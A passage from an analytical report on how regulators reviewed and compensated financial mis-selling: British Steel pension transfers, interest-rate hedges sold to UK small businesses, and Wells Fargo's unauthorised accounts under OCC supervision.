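The reviewer then tests the recommendation and the reasons for it against twelve examples of unsuitable advice. One is advising a transfer when the customer will depend on income from the scheme, as this steelworker will. Another is advising a transfer when the customer wants to retire early but could do so without leaving the scheme. An adviser who gives "flexibility" as a reason must show what the customer needed it for, such as extra income until the state pension starts, and why a transfer was a suitable way to get it.

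None of the twelve is decisive. For example, a dying member who depends on the scheme's income may still have good reason to transfer, to leave money to the family. The reviewer therefore weighs everything and decides whether the advice was more likely than not unsuitable, based on what a competent adviser could have known at the time. A later rise in share prices does not make bad advice suitable. According to the FCA's training slides, suitability depends on the recommendation, not the process behind it, so a careless adviser can pass if the recommendation was right.

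If the advice fails, the reviewer considers whether the customer would probably have transferred anyway, even with proper advice, before anyone calculates compensation. If so, the bad advice did not cause the loss. The reviewer must also explain each decision in enough detail for a second person to form a view without opening the file.

### Incomplete files and tidy ones

Reviewers can infer some missing information. If a file does not mention the customer's health, they assume it was good. If the space for other assets is blank and the customer was spending nearly everything they earned, reviewers may assume the customer had no other assets. When too much is missing to judge the advice, they record a "material information gap" and count the file as unclear.

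The FCA's *Transcript for DBAAT video* tells reviewers to grade an incomplete file only when the advice looks unsuitable whatever the missing information might show. The British Steel instructions allow a few exceptions, such as when a customer is close to death. An incomplete file can therefore be graded unsuitable but is seldom graded suitable, so the share of advice graded suitable is likely to understate how much of it was.

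| Files | Suitable | Unclear | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA's first review, 2015–16 (29 files) | 35% | 59% | 6% |
| FCA's later review, whole market (377 files) | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| FCA's later review, British Steel (192 files) | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| Firms' own grading in the British Steel redress scheme (2,186 cases) | 49.1% | 1.6% | 49.4% |

Between 47% and 79% of the advice in the British Steel sample was unsuitable, depending on how much of the advice in the unclear files was suitable. For the whole market, the same calculation gives 17% to 45%. The British Steel sample is therefore slightly worse even if all the advice in its unclear files was suitable and all the advice in the whole market's unclear files was unsuitable. Sampling error could explain a gap that small, but such extreme assumptions are unlikely to be right. A more serious worry is that the 192 files came from only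 28 of some 369 firms, so a few bad firms could dominate the sample. International Adviser's *Less than half of firms give suitable pension transfer advice* reports that four firms heavily skewed an earlier FCA result, in which 48% of the advice from 18 firms was suitable.

In the redress scheme, firms that lacked information had to ask the customer for it and follow up twice. Very few cases remained unclear, and the share rated suitable was more than double that in the FCA's sample. This may be because most of the missing facts favoured the adviser, but the firms were also grading their own advice, and many of the worst cases had already gone through other channels. The ombudsman upheld 55% of the 344 complaints it resolved during the scheme, which suggests that some firms were lenient, although people who complain are not a random sample.

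The reported share of suitable advice can depend on how a regulator counts files where suitability is unclear. In 2026 the FCA said that an estimated 54% of the British Steel advice was suitable, which appears to be 100% minus its 46% estimate for unsuitable advice. Its reviewers could confirm that advice was suitable in only 21% of the files they read.

Tidy files cause the opposite problem, because they can hide bad advice. The National Audit Office describes a steelworker it calls John, who had a pension worth £600,000. His adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away if he transferred, and guaranteed that the new pension would not lose money. John signed after two 20-minute meetings. His file may well mention none of this and contain only a signed statement that he understood the risks. Under the FCA's instructions, reviewers may not accept such a signature as sufficient proof that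 the firm followed the rules, and they can use information from the customer. But without John's account, a reviewer would have had little chance of learning about the tickets.

### Too slow for a sale that lasted months

The FCA was worried about transfers before the British Steel case. In April 2015 it saw a "strong likelihood of consumer detriment", and that October it began the review of 29 files. It considered the sample too small to justify action and in December 2016 started a second review, of 71 files, which finished in July 2018, five months after the steelworkers' deadline. The review that included the 192 British Steel files began only in June 2018 and, together with the related investigations, cost about £6.7 million.

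A count of transfer requests would have alerted the FCA sooner. An average of 166 members a year had left the scheme over the previous ten years, but by September 2017 the administrators were processing hundreds of requests. The FCA did not regulate the administrators and did not have their figures. The routine returns it received from advisers did not show how many transfers they were arranging, and only five of the 369 firms were big enough to have regular contact with the FCA.

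Also in September 2017, the FCA received reports of advisers approaching steelworkers in Port Talbot. The Complaints Commissioner found that it took no action because the reports were vague and named no regulated firm. The FCA says it first received "actionable intelligence" at a conference on 7 and 8 November. After that it moved faster, holding seminars for 151 advisers and getting ten high-risk firms to stop giving transfer advice by March. In December it helped the trustees write to about 12,000 members who had asked for a quotation. The letter urged caution and warned of investment scams, but did not mention that a regulated adviser might give them unsuitable advice. Members had completed 2,054 transfers by January 2018, and nearly three-quarters of the eventual total were still to come.

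The steelworkers gave little warning. In a union survey in December 2017, 91% of the 288 people who answered the question believed their adviser had acted in their best interests. By early 2022, only 25% of those advised to transfer had taken a complaint to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme for failed firms, although the ombudsman was upholding 98% of complaints about unsuitable advice.

The National Audit Office concluded that the arrangements for protecting members had been inadequate and that the FCA had had limited insight into the market in summer 2017, though it did not judge the FCA's individual decisions. In March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner went further and upheld a complaint that the FCA was "consistently behind the curve". The FCA rejects this as hindsight and says it acted reasonably on what it knew, but accepts that regulators shared information poorly. The Commissioner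 has the stronger argument on at least one point, because the FCA could have written to the firms it had licensed to give transfer advice and asked which were advising steelworkers.

### A redress scheme that came after the losses had shrunk

The FCA at first relied on customers to complain. In May 2020 it also decided that 45 firms should review their past advice. By 2021 the FCA had found through research that many steelworkers would never complain, because they did not know whether the advice had been bad or felt awkward about accusing a local adviser. To impose a consumer redress scheme, the FCA needed evidence of widespread or regular failure and of loss to customers, and had to show that a scheme was desirable. Its scheme came into force in February 2023.

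Firms had until 28 March 2023 to identify their British Steel customers and until 28 September to grade the advice. They then had to calculate the loss in each unsuitable case and make any cash offers by 28 December. Customers did not need to complain. When a firm graded its own advice as suitable, it had to send the customer's details to the FCA, which reminded the customer that the ombudsman could look at the case independently.

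The redress scheme produced offers of £8.7 million to 360 people. Nazir's *FCA's British Steel pensions redress scheme pays out just £8.7m* reports that the FCA had expected £50 million. Offers through all routes, including complaints and earlier reviews, totalled about £106 million to at least 1,870 people, according to *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024), a joint report by the FCA, the ombudsman and the compensation scheme for failed firms. Under the redress scheme, the calculation showed no loss in 70% of the cases where advice was unsuitable. In an earlier skilled person review, it showed no loss in 47 of 166 such cases, and the other 119 customers received offers averaging about £162,000.

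Much of the difference came from the price of annuities, policies that pay a guaranteed income for life. Compensation is the cost of replacing the lost pension with an annuity, minus the value of the customer's current pension pot. In an invented but plausible example, the annuity costs £450,000 and the pot holds £380,000, so the customer is owed £70,000. Two years later, interest rates have risen and the same annuity costs £340,000. Even if the pot has fallen to £360,000, the customer is now owed nothing.

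The FCA defends this calculation as close to what a court would do, and on the day it is made, the pot should be enough to replace the lost pension. But two steelworkers who received the same bad advice could get very different sums if firms assessed them two years apart. Brian Nimmo of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Pensions Expert's *British Steel redress hit by falling annuity prices*, called this "a glaring disparity of outcomes". A customer who does not buy an annuity straight away also still bears the investment risk. The Complaints Commissioner concluded that redress had not put steelworkers back where they would have been, but did not find that the FCA had unreasonably rejected any sufficiently developed alternative. Campaigners had suggested buying annuities for the steelworkers in bulk, but discussions never got beyond an exploratory stage.

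### When the adviser had gone out of business

Many advisers were small firms, and a single bad transfer could cost more than they had. The FCA wanted 45 firms to review their past advice, but 17 could not afford to and were in insolvency proceedings by early 2022. Professional indemnity insurance should have paid for claims, but it covers only complaints made during the policy year, so a firm that was insured when it gave bad advice in 2017 needed new cover for a complaint in 2021. By then premiums had risen from 1–1.5% of turnover to 3–6%, and some insurers refused to cover British Steel advice at all.

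Customers of a failed firm can claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which raises its money through a levy on other financial firms, so more careful advisers pay for others' mistakes. The scheme could award at most £50,000 if the firm failed before April 2019 and £85,000 if it failed later. John, whose adviser was insolvent, received £74,000. Others did much worse, with individual losses as high as £489,000. By early 2022 the scheme had calculated losses of £55.3 million on the claims it upheld and awarded £37.3 million. The £18 million shortfall fell on 263 people, an average of about £68,000 each.

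In April 2022, more than four years after the transfer deadline, the FCA introduced emergency rules to stop firms from disposing of assets they might need for compensation. Another eleven firms still became insolvent after the redress scheme began. Their customers lost the automatic review and had to make a claim themselves. The compensation scheme wrote to the customers it could trace, but tracing them again depended on the state of the firms' files.

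## Interest-rate hedging sold to small businesses: a pilot sample, then banks reviewing their own sales

In 2012, the banks that had sold interest-rate hedges to small businesses agreed to review their own sales and compensate customers. Unlike many of the small firms that advised steelworkers, the banks could afford to pay for their mistakes. They also got the supervisor to exclude about a third of the sales from the review.

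A business that borrows at a variable rate pays more when interest rates rise. An interest-rate hedge is a contract, usually separate from the loan, that limits this risk. The FSA's *Interest rate hedging products*, a summary of its first findings in June 2012, describes four kinds. A swap fixes the customer's rate, a cap sets a maximum, and a collar keeps the rate between a minimum and a maximum. A structured collar works like a collar, except that the customer's rate may rise if market rates fall below the minimum. Many buyers complained that nobody had properly explained to them that this could happen.

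### A hotel with a swap

Suppose in 2007 a hotel takes out a ten-year, interest-only loan of £1 million at 1.5 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. It also buys a ten-year swap, under which it pays the bank 5.25% a year on £1 million and receives the base rate on the same amount. Whatever happens to the base rate, the hotel pays 6.75% in total, or £67,500 a year.

By March 2009 the Bank of England had cut the base rate to 0.5%. The hotel's loan interest was then only £20,000 a year, but it also owed £47,500 a year on the swap, so it still paid £67,500 in total.

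To end the swap early, the hotel had to pay a break cost, roughly what the bank would lose by releasing it. If the swap had eight years left and new eight-year swaps had a fixed rate of 3.25%, the bank would lose two percentage points, or £20,000, every year. Discounted to the day the hotel left, those eight payments would be worth about £139,000, or 14% of the loan. Longer swaps were far more expensive to leave. With 20 years left and a rate of 2.5% on new swaps, the break cost would be about 43% of the loan. The FSA's *Interest Rate Hedging Products* (2013), a report on a pilot review of sales, mentions real break costs of more than 40%.

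The FSA found that in a high proportion of the sales it examined, the bank had not told the customer enough to work out how large the break cost, the charge for leaving the swap early, might be. A swap that turned out badly was not necessarily mis-sold, because a customer who wanted a fixed rate and knew what leaving might cost got what they asked for.

Banks usually made money on a swap by charging a fixed rate slightly above the wholesale rate at which they covered their own risk. A gap of 0.2 percentage points on the hotel's swap would earn the bank £2,000 a year for ten years, with no visible fee. Bigger or longer swaps earned more, which may help explain why some exceeded or outlasted the loans they hedged. The FSA found that rewards and incentives had driven poor selling, but did not publish what staff earned. John Swift, the barrister who later reviewed the FSA's handling of the case,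 criticises the FSA in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) for never establishing why sales surged between 2005 and 2008. The banks might have been replacing profits lost elsewhere, or might have had weak controls.

### From newspaper stories to 173 files

Customers had little reason to complain until interest rates fell. According to the High Court's judgment in *APPG v FCA* (2025), a later challenge to the FCA, the FSA received the first warnings in 2010. Over the next two years it heard from customers and from its own employees, but few of the early complaints succeeded and it opened no formal investigation. In March 2012 the Daily Telegraph and Sunday Telegraph published a series of articles about affected businesses. More than 40 MPs formed a group to press the issue, and a campaign called Bully-Banks collected evidence from customers.

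The FCA (2021) says the problem was harder to spot because the loans sold alongside the hedges were mostly unregulated. Swift did not accept this as an excuse. The hedges themselves were regulated, and Swift said the FSA should have listened to whistleblowers and noticed that banks were selling derivatives to small firms.

After the newspaper articles, the FSA spent two months reading sales files, listening to phone calls and talking to more than 100 customers who had come forward. In an internal paper of 31 May 2012, it said it had evidence of poor selling but not enough to force banks to pay, because its sample of files was not "statistically significant". On 29 June the FSA announced a voluntary agreement with Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and RBS, and other banks soon joined.

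Before the full review began, each bank tried out the process on a small number of sales. The FSA looked at 173 of these, from eight banks, and found that more than 90% had broken at least one of its rules.

The main weakness of this result was how the files were chosen. The FSA had asked the banks for their more complex cases, and it warned that the results might not represent all sales. The sample size mattered less, because a random sample of 173 files would measure a rate of 90% to within about 4.5 percentage points. If only 5% of a bank's sales were complex and 95% of those broke a rule, while half of its simple sales did, a pilot of complex cases would suggest a rate of 95% when the true rate was 52%. According to IBTimes UK, Stephen Hester, the chief executive of RBS, told investors that he expected his bank to have a lower rate because 95% of its products were straightforward, "such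 as capping or fixing". But fixing a rate means buying a swap, and the hotel's swap shows that a simple product can carry a large break cost.

About 80% of the sales that banks reviewed eventually led to an offer of redress. This is not a breach rate, since some breaches caused no loss and customers with structured collars received redress automatically. Still, the pilot had not badly exaggerated the problem among eligible customers. Nobody could have known that from the 173 files alone, and the 90% figure gave no information about the customers the banks would exclude.

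The pilot was more useful as a test of the method. Difficult cases suited that purpose because the banks and the reviewers checking them were likely to disagree on those cases. The two groups did disagree about both breaches and compensation, and the reviewers' views prevailed. Customers also supplied evidence missing from the files, as they later did for British pension transfers. One produced a bank document showing that the bank had disclosed break costs poorly. Another said the bank had wrongly presented the hedge as a condition of the loan, which supported the evidence already on file.

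### How the banks judged themselves

The banks agreed to compensate eligible customers for every structured collar without examining whether the sale had broken the rules. They reviewed swaps and ordinary collars unless the customer opted out, and caps only if the customer asked. They also agreed to include sales going back to December 2001 and to ignore legal time limits.

For each reviewed sale, the bank decided whether it had broken the rules and, if so, what the customer would have done otherwise. If the hotel would have bought no hedge, the bank had to cancel the swap for free and refund all payments. If the hotel would have bought a different hedge, it received that hedge and a refund of the difference. The replacement had to be simple, with a potential break cost of no more than 7.5% of the amount hedged. For example, the hotel might have received a three-year swap and a refund of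 everything it had paid after the third year. If the hotel would have bought the same swap anyway, it received nothing. Customers could also claim for other losses the sale had caused, such as overdraft charges.

Much of the money therefore depended on what the customer would have chosen, and the bank had an obvious interest in the answer. To counter this, each bank had to appoint and pay an independent reviewer, approved by the FSA, who assessed every case and could overrule the bank. The reviewers were skilled persons under section 166, mostly from large accountancy, consultancy and law firms.

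Swift found the reviewers competent and independent, and saw no sign that the banks had tried to go back on the agreement. The arrangement had worked better than Lloyds's handling of PPI complaints, where staff had assumed from the start that the bank's sales were sound. Swift still objected that the banks were "judges in their own cause". A customer who rejected an offer could not appeal within the scheme. The smallest firms could go to the ombudsman, but the others had to sue.

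Customers also could not read the agreement that governed their cases, because it contained a confidentiality clause. The FCA argued for years that publishing the agreement would be a crime, and the banks consented to its release only after the Treasury Committee intervened. The FCA has since accepted that the clause was a mistake.

No one systematically compared the banks' results at the time. Swift did so years later and found that some banks had cancelled hedges outright more often than others. This does not prove unfairness, because the banks may have had different kinds of customers, but Swift could not assure the FCA that similar businesses had been treated alike.

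By late 2016 the banks had processed 30,784 sales. They excluded 10,577, about a tenth of eligible customers opted out, and the banks reviewed more than 18,000 of the remaining sales. The FCA's figures imply that customers accepted roughly 14,000 offers, worth £2.2 billion in total, or about £160,000 each. Running the scheme cost the banks a further £920 million, or 42p for every pound of redress. The FSA had expected the work to take six to twelve months, but most cases took until autumn 2015. One reviewer was still dealing with claims for further losses when Swift's review began in 2019.

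### Too big to compensate

The FSA wanted to help businesses that were unlikely to have understood what they were buying. Its "sophistication test" excluded customers that met two of three conditions: turnover above £6.5 million, a balance sheet above £3.26 million, or more than 50 employees. Company law uses the same limits to decide which firms may file simpler accounts.

These limits measure a business's size, not its knowledge of derivatives. During the pilot, the FSA realised the limits could exclude a farm because it owned land and hired seasonal workers. In January 2013 it readmitted businesses of this kind if their hedges totalled £10 million or less. But it also began applying the limits to whole groups of companies and excluded customers with more than £10 million of hedges.

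A bank could also exclude a smaller customer by showing that the customer had understood the product, though this happened in only 291 cases. But a large customer could not get into the scheme by showing that it had not understood the product, which was one of the excluded businesses' main complaints.

Their other main complaint was that they had no other way to seek redress. Most were too big to use the ombudsman. Businesses, unlike private individuals, generally could not sue over breaches of the FSA's selling rules and had to find other legal grounds. Excluded customers made 668 complaints to their banks, which upheld only 11% of them. But when they brought legal claims, the banks paid in 63% of the 193 cases, mostly through settlements. These payments and other benefits came to about £278 million, an average of £2.3 million per successful claim.

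The gap between 11% and 63% is a reason to doubt that the banks handled complaints fairly when no independent reviewer was checking them, though unfair handling may not explain all of it. Businesses that sue probably have larger losses and better evidence than those that only complain, and a bank may settle a weak claim to save legal costs. The banks won 12 of the 14 cases that reached judgment.

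The FCA later estimated that between 11% and 33% of the hedges sold to excluded customers might have been mis-sold, with uncompensated losses of between £200 million and £3 billion. The upper loss figure is 15 times the lower, which suggests the FCA had little idea how large the losses were.

### What Swift found, and the FCA's answer

In June 2012, the FSA first proposed that banks review sales to all retail clients, the class of customer its rules protected most. Several banks wanted to limit the whole scheme to unsophisticated customers, and the FSA had agreed by 27 June, the day after one of its committees met. Swift's team had more than a million documents but found no record of why the FSA agreed, and no former official who gave evidence could explain it. Martin Wheatley, the FSA's chief executive at the time, did not cooperate. Swift attributed much of the haste to deadlines the FSA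 had set itself, at the end of June 2012 and on 31 January 2013, when it made its final concessions.

The Treasury had also been pressing the FSA to cut the cost. At a meeting in January 2013, an official said that bank chief executives had lobbied hard, especially those of the two partly state-owned banks. The Independent reported that ministers had pushed the FSA to "go easy on the banks". Swift nevertheless concluded that the FSA had acted independently, because it was already moving towards the banks' position and because a director's own minute of one meeting persuaded Swift that the team had left determined to decide for itself.

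The review, published in December 2021, accepted that a voluntary agreement was a reasonable way to help the customers it covered. But it called excluding the others a serious error, made without consultation or analysis of who would lose out. It also found that the FSA had given too little attention to possible enforcement action, and so had no workable alternative if the talks failed (Jones, 2021).

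The FCA accepted that its predecessor, the FSA, had kept poor records and been too secretive, but it defended the exclusion. It argued that some businesses were close to collapse and could not wait for a long investigation, that the FSA had limited proof of mis-selling, and that there is no evidence the banks would have agreed to cover everyone. Swift replied that there could be no such evidence, because the FSA had never insisted that they cover everyone.

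A group of MPs and peers asked the High Court to overturn the FCA's refusal to seek more redress, and lost in March 2025. The judge ruled that the FCA's disagreement with Swift was rational, but did not rule that Swift was wrong.

The FCA's defence is fairly convincing for June 2012. Two-thirds of the sales entered a scheme that offered many customers more than a court would have, and they could have lost that offer if the talks had broken down. The defence is much less convincing for January 2013, because by then the FSA had spent six months on the pilot and had opened 133 more files to check how the sophistication test worked. It could have asked the banks for a random sample of sales to excluded customers and found out how many of those sales had broken the rules. Instead, it changed the test again without knowing how much mis-selling it was leaving out.

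### Who should decide, and who should set the limits

Swift recommended that in future complex cases the independent reviewers should make the decisions, with a right of appeal. The FCA objected that this could delay redress. An appeal stage probably would, but the first decision seems unlikely to take longer, since the reviewers were already assessing every case after the bank had. The bank would still need to supply the files and answer questions about its products and systems, but its staff would not need to make the first decision on whether their employer owes money.

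Independent reviewers would not solve inconsistency. Swift doubted that any single firm could handle 20,000 cases, and several firms will judge some similar cases differently. The supervisor therefore has to compare their results as they come in and regrade some of the files itself.

The supervisor should decide the scope of a review, and to do so it needs evidence about the people it would leave out as well as those it would include. The FCA later gathered such evidence in British motor finance by drawing a random sample across the market. A supervisor can act urgently without permanently excluding anyone. Swift suggested that the FSA could have identified the most vulnerable businesses and protected them first, while negotiating with each bank separately over a review of all its sales. The banks might have refused, so the FSA needed to have an investigation under way before negotiations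 began.

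## Wells Fargo: staff reports and account patterns that supervisors did not follow up

Wells Fargo's US supervisor had more evidence of mis-selling than Britain's FSA had in the hedging case, but did less with it. For about five years it received reports that branch staff were cheating to meet sales goals, and it did not investigate the cause.

Wells Fargo is one of the largest banks in the United States. Its retail arm, the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches with about 100,000 staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, focused mainly on whether the bank was financially sound.

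### Eight products for every household

Branch staff had goals for how many checking accounts, savings accounts, credit cards and other products they sold, and these goals generally rose each year. Under the slogan "Going for Gr-Eight", the bank aimed to double the number of products per customer to eight. By the second quarter of 2010, the bank had reached a record 6.06 products per household.

Pressure to sell was the reason employees gave most often for breaking the rules, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), an inquiry by the bank's independent directors. Bonuses contributed, but many staff feared losing their jobs if they missed a goal, which sometimes happened. In areas such as Los Angeles and Arizona, some senior managers called subordinates several times a day to ask about sales.

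When examiners asked about incentives in January 2010, Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, told them that the bank capped branch incentives at 10% to 20% of total cash pay to keep motivation in check. But a cap on bonuses does not relieve the pressure on employees who fear dismissal. In 2013 the OCC briefly reviewed the bonus scheme and found nothing in it that would encourage aggressive selling.

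Several ways staff met their goals left patterns in the bank's data. Some new accounts received no real deposit, and some credit cards were never activated. Some employees moved a customer's money from an existing account into a new one so that the customer seemed to have funded it, a practice the bank called simulated funding. The records would show a transfer between two accounts in the same name, often with little activity afterwards. An unwanted enrolment in online bill payment might show only one very small payment. Some employees changed one to three digits in an unusual number of customers' phone numbers.

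Other practices are much harder to see in the data. If an employee falsely told a customer that a checking account came only in a package, and the customer agreed to the package, the records show an ordinary sale.

### Reports and responses

Two reviews reconstructed what the OCC, the bank's supervisor, knew and when: the OCC's own *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) and an audit by the Treasury's inspector general, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020). Much of the evidence came from the EthicsLine, a hotline on which Wells Fargo employees reported misconduct.

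| Date | Signal | The OCC's response |
|---|---|---|
| From 2005 | Reports to the bank's board list sales violations as the largest group of hotline cases and dismissals | Received the same reports from early 2010 at the latest, with no record of looking for the cause |
| January 2010 | Examiners ask Tolstedt about some 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming incentive plans | Did not investigate further after hearing Tolstedt's explanation |
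| March 2010 | Examiners find that the bank lacks a company-wide system for handling complaints | Told the bank to build one, extended the deadline three times and closed the order in October 2013 |
| 2011 | Gaming of incentives remains the most common hotline allegation | Replaced a planned 66-day review of staff incentives with a 20-day look at how the bank's auditors covered pay |
| October and December 2013 | The Los Angeles Times reports forged signatures and accounts opened without customers' knowledge | Met executives in January 2014 and planned an examination for the 2015 financial year |
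| May 2015 | The City of Los Angeles sues the bank | Began examining sales practices across the bank and ordered five sets of improvements in June |
| September 2016 | The bank settles with the city and two federal agencies for $185 million | Imposed $35 million of the penalties and ordered the bank to compensate customers |

The two reviews differ slightly on the complaint system. The OCC's reviewers found that examiners closed the order before the bank had fully corrected the problem. The inspector general reports that the bank had met the most significant original requirements and that examiners moved the remaining work into a broader order. Either way, the company-wide system was unfinished in 2016. Wells Fargo's compliance staff eventually searched customer complaints from January 2014 to September 2015 and found about 45,000 that might involve improper sales. But the process the bank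 built under the order did not cover whistleblowers, so finishing it on time would not have brought customer complaints and whistleblower reports together.

In July 2010, examiners read 14 hotline cases, chosen from all types of allegation, and found no fault with how the bank had resolved them. This was the wrong test, because a bank can investigate every report properly and fire every employee who cheats while its sales goals keep leading others to cheat. The OCC's reviewers likewise criticized the examiners for concentrating on the bank's processes and neglecting the information those processes produced.

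The OCC also handled whistleblower cases poorly. Between March 2012 and September 2016, its team responsible for large banks received 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices at Wells Fargo, few enough for one person to read in a day or two. Reviewers found no documents in the team's files for eight of them. The agency kept whistleblower cases in three separate systems, none of which tracked a case from the first report to its resolution.

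### What an examiner could have worked out

Both reviews had the benefit of hindsight. In January 2010 Tolstedt told examiners that the number of complaints was high mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated and dealt with. This was plausible, since a company that encourages staff to report misconduct should expect more reports.

However, the bank's own figures gave a reason to doubt that a culture of openness was the full explanation. For 2009, the bank listed 667 hotline cases about sales and 242 related dismissals and resignations, or about 36 departures for every 100 cases. Openness could explain the large number of reports, but not why so many of them led to someone leaving. Like the uphold rate for payment protection insurance, this ratio was more informative than the number of complaints.

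The figures justified a closer look, but an examiner could not reasonably have accused the bank of systematic mis-selling based on them. They did not show that employees were opening accounts without consent on a huge scale. If the branches had about 100,000 staff then, as in later years, only one in 400 had left because of sales violations. "Gaming" could also have meant claiming credit for a colleague's sale, which cheats the bank but does not harm the customer. Reading 50 of the sales cases would have shown the examiner what staff were doing, and the bank could have told the examiner how many new accounts customers never used.

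Wells Fargo tracked the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. MarketWatch's *10 shocking passages from the Wells Fargo report on aggressive sales practices* quotes the directors' description of this measure, the "Rolling Funding Rate", which fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. By then, more than one new account in five had no real deposit. Customers can have innocent reasons for leaving an account empty, but simulated funding could also make an unwanted account look funded, so the problem may have been worse than the rate suggested. Together, the falling rate and the many hotline reports about sales would have been a strong case for an examination.

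The examiners gave the inspector general several reasons for not carrying one out. Banks do not fail because of deposit accounts, so the OCC treated sales practices as low risk. After the financial crisis, the team was dealing with major orders on money laundering and mortgage foreclosures. It planned its work six to 18 months ahead and found the plan hard to change. American Banker reports that more than 60 people supervised Wells Fargo, but examiners said the group responsible for compliance was understaffed. The examiners also trusted the bank because of its good reputation.

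These reasons partly explain the decisions of 2010. But according to the inspector general, examiners could change their plans during the year under the OCC's handbook, and were supposed to do some testing even in low-risk areas.

The same reasons are much weaker for January 2014, after the newspaper articles. Executives told the examiners that the bank had dismissed 30 people, which the examiners considered immaterial at a bank with about 200,000 employees. But the Los Angeles Times had reported that these 30 people worked in branches in one region, so the bank's total workforce was the wrong comparison. The OCC had also been receiving reports on dismissals for four years, and the bank's figure for 2009 alone was 242 departures. Comparing the two numbers would have given the examiners a clear reason to ask for the national total.

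### More than a thousand dismissals a year

John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, told the Senate in *Testimony of John Stumpf* (2016) that the bank had dismissed about 1% of its branch staff every year for sales violations. The total was about 5,300 people, far more than 30, from investigations it opened between January 2011 and March 2016.

In 2015, examiners asked how many employees Wells Fargo had dismissed over sales practices and received a misleading answer. According to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's chief risk officer, had known by 2013 that the bank dismissed 1,000 or more people a year for this reason. In May 2015, Anderson told examiners about 30 dismissals and then another 160. Anderson argued at a hearing that the OCC already had the information. The Comptroller ruled that this did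 not excuse an incomplete answer, fined Anderson $10 million and banned her from banking. The ruling against Anderson is sound, but if the OCC did have better figures in its files, its examiners should not have needed to rely on what an executive told them.

Dismissals are also hard to interpret because their number depends on how hard a firm looks for misconduct. The independent directors found that both allegations and departures peaked at the end of 2013 and then fell steadily. But the OCC's decision cites bank documents showing that hotline reports rose in 2015 and that cases at the team that screened sales allegations rose 39% in the first part of 2016. The two sources may have counted different cases, and the bank also changed its monitoring several times in these years. A supervisor therefore needs to know how a firm detects misconduct in order to interpret its dismissal numbers.

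At Wells Fargo, the screening team referred very few of the allegations it received to the bank's investigators. If someone reported that a colleague was opening accounts without consent, the team checked what share of that colleague's new accounts lacked a customer's signature. If the share was below 15%, it closed the case unless a customer had also complained. If it was between 15% and 40%, the team emailed the employee's managers to recommend training. The team called customers only if the share was above 40% or more than 100 accounts lacked signatures. It spoke to five customers at most, and generally needed three to confirm the problem before it referred the case.

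This was a very weak test. Suppose a banker opened one account in five without consent, and the team reached five of that banker's customers at random. The chance that at least three of them had an unauthorised account would be about 6%. For a banker who opened half of their accounts without consent, it would still be only 50%. In 2014 the team referred 693 of the 10,964 allegations it handled in this way, or about 6%. An examiner who saw only those 693 would have badly underestimated how often staff were making allegations.

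The bank also searched its data for employees with many cases of suspected simulated funding. In 2013 it used fixed limits, such as 50 suspicious accounts in five months. It paused the search that December. When it resumed in July 2014, it flagged only employees above the 99.99th percentile, about four a month. In April 2015 it lowered the threshold to the 99.95th percentile and flagged about 18 a month.

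A percentile rule selects the same share of staff no matter how common the practice is. If every banker had opened twice as many suspicious accounts, the ranking would have stayed the same and the bank would still have flagged about 18 people a month. The bank could use the rule to find the most extreme individuals, but not to tell whether the problem was growing or had a common cause. The OCC found that Anderson did not tell examiners about these thresholds in 2015.

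The OCC estimated that the bank's searches caught about 700 employees, who had opened some 24,500 accounts with simulated funding. The consulting firm PwC later flagged about a million such accounts from 2013 to September 2016. The estimate of 24,500 is rough and may be too low, because it counts only one month's activity for each employee. Even ten times that number would be about a quarter of the accounts PwC flagged.

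### Searching the accounts for suspects

PwC began its search in September 2015, after the bank asked it to identify customers who might have paid fees on accounts they had not requested. It examined 82 million deposit accounts and nearly 11 million credit cards that the bank had opened since 2011. It flagged about 1.5 million deposit accounts with transactions consistent with improper conduct, and about 565,000 cards that the customer had never activated or used. The combined figure of roughly 2.1 million accounts became public in September 2016.

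A year later the total was 3.5 million. The longer period explains most of the increase, but not all of it. Wells Fargo (2017) published the figures from which the shares below follow:

| Period and method | Accounts searched | Accounts flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 to mid-2015, first method | 93.5 million | 2.1 million | 2.2% |
| May 2011 to mid-2015, revised method | 93.5 million | 2.55 million | 2.7% |
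| Added periods, back to January 2009 and forward to September 2016 | about 71.5 million | 981,000 | 1.4% |
| Whole period, revised method | about 165 million | 3.5 million | 2.1% |

About 450,000 of the additional accounts, almost a third of the increase, came from applying a revised method to years that PwC had already searched. This raised the estimate by a fifth without any new accounts to examine, so the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst decides which accounts to count.

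The bank told PwC to include any account that it could not rule out as unauthorized, so the 3.5 million accounts it flagged could include some that customers had requested, such as a credit card kept for emergencies and never activated. The search also flagged about 528,000 enrolments in online bill payment, which are not part of the 3.5 million. Some of those customers may have tried the service once and lost interest.

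Most of the flagged accounts could be genuine even if the search was quite accurate, because genuine accounts are much more common. In an invented example, a bank opens 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are unauthorised. A search flags 900 of these, but it also flags 1,980 genuine accounts, because 2% of the 99,000 genuine accounts look the same. Fewer than a third of the 2,880 flagged accounts are unauthorised, and the search has missed 100 unauthorised accounts.

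Anderson argued that false positives like these had inflated PwC's figures. The OCC replied that the figures were probably too low, because they left out debit cards and practices such as misleading customers about packages. Both objections are reasonable, and the agency did not settle on an exact number, but it didn't need one to show that the problem was widespread. PwC flagged about 1.9 million accounts for 2013 to September 2016, so even if only one in ten was unauthorised, that would be 190,000.

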